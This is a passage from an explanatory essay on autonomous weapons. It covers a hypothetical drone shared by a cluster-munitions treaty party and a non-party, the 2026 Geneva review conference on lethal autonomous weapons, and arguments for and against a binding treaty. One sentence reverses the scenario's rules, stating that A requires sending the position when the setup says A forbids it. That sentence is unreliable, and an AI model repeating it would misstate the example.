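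Treaty duties can create a harder case. The Convention on Cluster Munitions (2008) bans its parties from using cluster munitions, which scatter many small bomblets, and from helping anyone else use them. Britain and Australia are parties, but the United States isn't. Suppose country A, a party, owns a surveillance drone that it shares with country B, which isn't a party. A's national rules forbid passing on a position for a cluster strike. B's ROE require every sensor to report, within 30 seconds, the position of artillery that is shelling friendly troops. The drone finds such a battery while B is controlling it, and the only unit in range is a rocket launcher that B has loaded with cluster munitions.

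Following the strictest rule doesn't help here, because A requires the system to send the position and B forbids it. No setting can satisfy both. A program built like the ethical governor, in which prohibitions always override obligations, would withhold the position. Soldiers might then die because an engineer chose a priority that neither government approved.

The first step is to ask A what its rule is for. Article 21 of the convention allows parties to join operations with states that might use cluster munitions, but a party may not expressly request their use when it alone controls the choice of munition. A's lawyers may conclude that a routine position report is acceptable. If they don't, the partners can split the message, so that the drone immediately warns the troops under fire to take cover but sends the battery's position to an officer from A, who releases it only to units with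 other ammunition. B would then have to accept a longer deadline or put one of its own drones over the area. The partners need to settle this before the flight because the software must be able to send the two messages separately and the officer must be on duty.

The drone could carry a separate rule file for each partner and switch files when control passes between them. This would resolve most differences in distances and approvals. It wouldn't solve the problem with cluster munitions, because A could still be assisting a banned strike by providing the drone, even while B controlled it.

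### The treaty talks in Geneva

A treaty on autonomous weapons could narrow the differences between partners, at least among those that joined it. The main talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement whose protocols restrict weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision.

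Its Seventh Review Conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026. A group of government experts had already reached consensus on elements of a possible instrument but had not determined its legal status, according to Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026). Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed formal negotiations on a binding text. Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports that around 100 countries favoured binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Ukraine, which is fighting a war with heavy drone use on both sides, was among the states that supported or were open to a protocol, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

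UN talks on autonomous weapons ended on 21 November with a compromise that gives the expert group two years to develop an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). Izumi Nakamitsu, the UN's disarmament chief, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding instrument was still possible. The International Committee of the Red Cross regretted the missed opportunity and pointed to an October vote in which 163 states had called for negotiations on an instrument.

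Those who would rely on existing law argue that distinction, proportionality and precaution already apply to every weapon. If a force can't use an autonomous weapon in compliance with these rules, the attack is already illegal. They add that new bans might rule out machines that would harm fewer civilians than the alternatives. Supporters of a treaty answer that existing law leaves too much to each state's judgement, and that autonomous weapons are hard to predict. The Red Cross wants to ban unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and to restrict the rest.

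From an engineer's point of view, the supporters' case for banning the targeting of people is good, because a machine can follow a rule about types of target more easily than it can weigh harm against advantage. A ban on unpredictable weapons would be much less useful until somebody specified how often a weapon may behave in ways its operator does not expect, and in what conditions.

InfoCom's *ΟΗΕ* (2026) reports that some observers and former officers suggest states should be ready to negotiate outside the consensus framework. States produced the cluster munitions treaty that way, and the United States and Russia did not join it. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons would probably be stronger than anything all 128 parties could accept, but it could leave more allies with duties that differ from one another's.

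A weapon that enters development now may reach the field after the expert group's mandate ends in 2028. Its designers could include a setting that removes people from the list of targets, so that the weapon could comply with a ban on targeting people without a redesign. They would still need the negotiators to decide whether a weapon that attacks a truck is targeting the driver.
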